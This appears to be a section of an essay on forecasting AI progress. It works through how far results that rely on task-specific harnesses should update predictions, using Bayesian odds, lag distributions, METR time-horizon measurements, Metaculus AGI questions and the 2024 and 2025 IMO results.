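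According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI first beat people at Diplomacy in late 2022, about three years earlier than in the story. If the later steps had followed at the same intervals as in the story, useful assistants would have arrived in 2023. But the winning system, Meta's Cicero, combined a language model with a separate planner built for Diplomacy. Kokotajlo later commented that the result had come faster than he expected but "in a less generalizeable way".

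The date of a milestone is therefore a useful signal only if the system reached it by the route the forecaster had in mind. Kokotajlo expected success at Diplomacy to show that developers could train a general model together with its harness. Cicero's early success was weak evidence for that, because people had built so much of the system specifically for Diplomacy.

The estimates by Davidson and colleagues give a rough idea of how far ahead a forecaster can see with a harness. Aschenbrenner estimates that training computation and algorithmic efficiency each improve about threefold per year, which combine to roughly tenfold. At that rate, general progress would match a fivefold gain from a harness in about 8 months and a twentyfold gain in about 16. This calculation assumes that general training eventually provides the same skill as the harness, which is less likely for a specialised harness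 component.

### The chance that a native result follows

The chance of a native result within a time τ after the milestone is

P(native within τ) = p · F(τ)

Here p is the chance that a native result ever comes, and F(τ) is the share of lags no longer than τ among milestones that get a native successor. If the chance of a successor is the same every month, the lags follow an exponential distribution, and F(τ) = 1 − 2^(−τ/m), where m is the median lag.

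Suppose p is 0.8 and the median lag is 12 months. Half of the eventual successors then come within a year, so the chance of a native result by then is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Three-quarters come within two years, so the chance rises to 0.60. The last column of the table gives the chance that a native result will still come if none has appeared by then, p(1 − F)/(1 − pF).

| Months since the milestone | F | Native result by then | Native result still to come if none so far |
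|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 29% | 23% | 74% |
| 12 | 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 24 | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| 48 | 94% | 75% | 20% |

A forecaster who starts out confident of absorption should therefore lower their estimate to even odds after two years without a successor. This applies only if developers are trying to build one, or at least testing new models on the task. For *Dota 2*, the long absence of a successor is much weaker evidence against absorption because the original developer stopped working on the game.

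Using the 19-month median of the nine finished lines in the list of observed lags lowers the chance to 28% at one year and 47% at two. Combining the 32-month median from the same list with p = 0.8 would count the failures twice, because that median already includes lines without a native result.

The value of p should depend on the parts of the harness. It can be high for advice about what to try next, which later models have often absorbed, but should be close to zero for a permission system or an independent proof checker. A native result has to do without every task-specific part that the milestone depended on. If there are three such parts, and each independently has a 90% chance of disappearing, p is only 73%.

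### How far one result should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a milestone on a broader prediction, for example that AI will do most mathematical research within ten years. The forecaster estimates how likely the milestone would be if the prediction were true and how likely if it were false. The ratio of these two numbers, the likelihood ratio, multiplies the odds:

odds after = odds before × P(milestone if true) / P(milestone if false)

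Suppose a native result has a probability of 0.8 if the prediction is true and 0.4 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the result moves even odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. For a scaffolded result, the probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.7, because a determined team can often reach a target with hand-built parts even when models are improving slowly. That ratio is only 1.14, which moves even odds to a probability of 53%. The scaffolded result therefore raises the forecast by 3.3 percentage points instead of 16.7, a discount of 80%.

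The second probability matters most in this example, and forecasters tend to neglect it. It is more informative to ask whether the team could have produced an impressive result without rapid progress than to ask whether rapid progress would have produced it. The answer depends on the team's parts, its budget and the number of attempts it could make.

A discount set for one prediction can't be reused for another. The 2024 IMO silver-medal result was strong evidence that a company could build a good prover for problems in Lean, since few people could have built one without real progress in that field. It was much weaker evidence that language models would soon do research in biology.

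### Counting a harness gain twice

Many forecasts extrapolate a trend in what the best systems can do. If those systems have been getting better harnesses all along, the trend already includes the resulting gains. Suppose the longest tasks agents can handle grew from 1 hour to 4 in a year, with better models contributing a factor of 3.2 and better harnesses a factor of 1.25. Continuing the trend gives 16 hours a year later. A forecaster who then adds 25% for better harnesses gets 20 hours and counts the harness gains twice.

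Adding the 25% would be right if the forecaster had extrapolated only the models' share, which gives 12.8 hours. Aschenbrenner makes a similar separation, adding computation and algorithmic efficiency together and counting unhobbling separately. But he also predicts another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and readers can count unhobbling twice when they use that prediction. GPT-4's performance already benefited from unhobbling, so someone who takes that whole jump as the baseline has no reason to add an ordinary amount of unhobbling to it.

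Old estimates of harness gains cause a similar error. Davidson and colleagues estimated that step-by-step prompting improved results on many benchmarks as much as a more than ninefold increase in training computation would. A forecaster can't add that gain to a 2026 model's abilities, because the model already writes out its reasoning without the prompt. Davidson and colleagues also say it is unclear how such gains change as training grows, or how much several enhancements can add when combined.

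To avoid counting a gain twice, a forecaster has to know which harness produced the trend. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes one of the most widely used trends. It tracks the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) stresses that this measures human labour, not how long an AI can work alone.

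METR uses two general harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, that it has not tuned for any one family of models. In ReAct, the model takes an action, receives the result and repeats. Before each action, Triframe calls the model once for strategic advice, several times to propose actions, and several more times to compare them. It then carries out the highest-rated action.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests whether the model developers' own harnesses outperform others. It compares Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. METR repeated each comparison on many random resamples of the results to account for chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

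The tester also looked for faults that might have held back the developers' harnesses, reading runs in which those harnesses did much worse and correcting the score where stray spaces or line breaks had made a right answer fail. Giving Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens hardly changed its time horizon. A better explanation for the harnesses' performance is that people normally use them interactively. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, even though no user was present.

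METR's trend therefore measures models more directly than a trend based on each company's best system would, but harnesses still affect it. Opus 4.5's main result came from ReAct and GPT-5's from Triframe, and preliminary tests suggest that each model does better in the harness METR used for it. The finding also covers only two models on METR's own tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the choice of harness changes scores by many points.

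The uncertainty about harnesses is much smaller than the uncertainty about the tasks. In January 2026, METR put Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A METR researcher, replying to the critical forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, explained that most of this uncertainty comes from the set of tasks. This uncertainty affects all models together, so differences between models are generally more reliable than the individual values.

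### How forecasting questions treat harnesses

The wording of a forecasting question can settle how much a harness counts. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a long-running question opened in 2020 asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an earlier version of the same question, requires one system to meet four conditions:

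- It passes a demanding form of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation.
- It answers at least 90% of a set of questions that test common sense through the meaning of pronouns.
- It matches the top quarter of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admissions test, after seeing fewer than ten such exams in training.
- It explores all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

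The system must also be "unified". It should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem, for example, or describe what it is doing in the game. This is meant to exclude systems "cobbled together" from sub-systems that each specialise in one task. A program that sent mathematics to AlphaProof and video games to a version of MuZero would fail, even if it met all four conditions. A language model with a shell and a memory could qualify, because those parts are not specific to any of the tasks.

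A question that requires a unified system is mainly about native results, so a milestone from a specialised system should move the forecast only as far as it makes a unified system more likely. In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025*, a prediction market based on the Metaculus question, one trader cited the "unified system" rule and *Montezuma's Revenge* as reasons for betting against it. The Metaculus forecasters' median was 17 October 2027 in a copy of the question from October 2025, and 23 August 2028 in the site's list of questions by July 2026.

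*Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community*, another prediction market, takes the opposite approach and allows "any amount of scaffolding". If nobody had run a decisive test by the deadline, its creator would judge whether one engineer could build a good enough system in four months. The question is about the whole system, so forecasters should not discount the harness at all. Stating the amount of engineering work is useful because the answer would otherwise depend on how hard people were willing to try.

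### The olympiad silver as a test

The 2024 silver is a good test of the different discounts because forecasters had published predictions before it, reacted to it at the time, and saw a native result a year later. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both researchers on the risks of AI, had disagreed publicly in early 2022. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win olympiad gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano counted a gold by then as one bit of credit for Yudkowsky, who had given it twice the probability.

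Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. This moves the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, a likelihood ratio of 2. Gold might also raise his probability of a sudden rather than gradual takeoff in AI abilities from 30% to 50%. A silver or bronze, which he thought much more likely, would change neither probability.

Christiano's rule discounted a result for the colour of the medal but not for the use of a harness. Under his terms in a related prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a system could write its proofs in a formal or an ordinary language, and could produce many candidates as long as it chose one. A gold from AlphaProof would have counted as much as one from a general language model.

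A rule of no change after a silver is hard to defend, because the market's probability of gold by the end of 2025 stood at 69% when the silver came. Christiano's figures imply a 24% chance of transformative AI by 2040 if no gold came, compared with 40% if it did. Someone who held those figures in 2022 and accepted the market's 69% in July 2024 should have moved to 0.69 × 40% + 0.31 × 24%, or about 35%. Two-thirds of the update was therefore due before anyone won gold, and the gold should have added only the last five points. This calculation attributes the whole change in the chance of gold to the silver, although other progress since 2022 also contributed.

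*AI achieves silver-medal standard* (2024), a LessWrong forum discussion named after Google DeepMind's announcement, contains reactions close to each of the three positions. One commenter called AlphaProof "a rather narrow RL system", similar to the original AlphaGo, and therefore little evidence about general AI. Another thought the problems suited brute force and expected the system to fail on almost any combinatorics problem. A third suggested updating partway towards the conclusions Christiano had set out for a gold medal.

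One commenter, who had bet $500 at even odds that AI would win IMO gold by 2026 (*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*), applied almost no discount to the result. He considered it a straightforward use of AlphaZero's method with a language model suggesting moves, and now thought he was very likely to win the bet.

Some of the disagreement was about the facts. One reader believed people had given AlphaProof the answers and left it only to prove them, which would have justified a much heavier discount on three of the four solved problems. The reader largely withdrew the claim after others pointed to posts by Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who had helped mark the solutions. Google DeepMind's detailed paper, which describes how the system proposed its own answers, came out only in 2025. Forecasters who react on the first day should keep a wide range for the discount, because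 they may not yet know what the human parts did.

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI gave separate forecasts for formal systems and language models.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| 70% chance that AlphaProof wins gold, if Google publishes its result | Google published none for AlphaProof, but a formal system from the company Harmonic solved five problems |
| 60% chance that at least one language model solves three problems | Two solved five |
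| 5% chance that a language model solves Problem 3 or 6, or finds a creative solution | Both solved Problem 3 |

The formal forecast looks reasonable, but the forecasts for language models were too low. A heavy discount on AlphaProof was compatible with a native gold arriving soon by another route, which Epoch AI underestimated. The 12-month example above would have given a 40% chance of a native gold by July 2025. The gold's arrival favours that forecast over one of 20%, but only by a factor of two, or one bit, the same amount that Yudkowsky won from Christiano.

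Epoch AI did not think language models had clearly caught up with AlphaProof. Its *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. The five problems the models solved were rated from 5 to 25, and the one they missed was rated 50. AlphaProof's hardest success in 2024 was rated 40, so the models never had a chance to match it. Problem 3, which is usually among the hardest, was rated only 25, and Epoch AI found that the obvious approach solved it. The event forecast at 5% had therefore happened as worded, but without the leap in ability that the forecast was about. A forecast tied to the difficulty of the solved problems would have avoided this.

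The method behind the IMO gold impressed many forecasters. thebayesian (2025), in *TheBayesian's Shortform*, considered a gold from Google DeepMind unsurprising, since the problems were easy and the 2024 system might have managed it too, but was surprised that an ordinary reasoning model from OpenAI had done so. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, written that month, likewise calls OpenAI's claim to have used only general-purpose techniques the most impressive part of its result.

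This reaction makes sense in terms of likelihood ratios. A specialised prover could have won gold in 2025 whether or not general models were improving quickly. A general model that wrote its own proofs was much less likely to win without that improvement, so its gold was stronger evidence about fields other than mathematics. The market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour with Christiano's agreement, but it would have paid the same for either kind of system.
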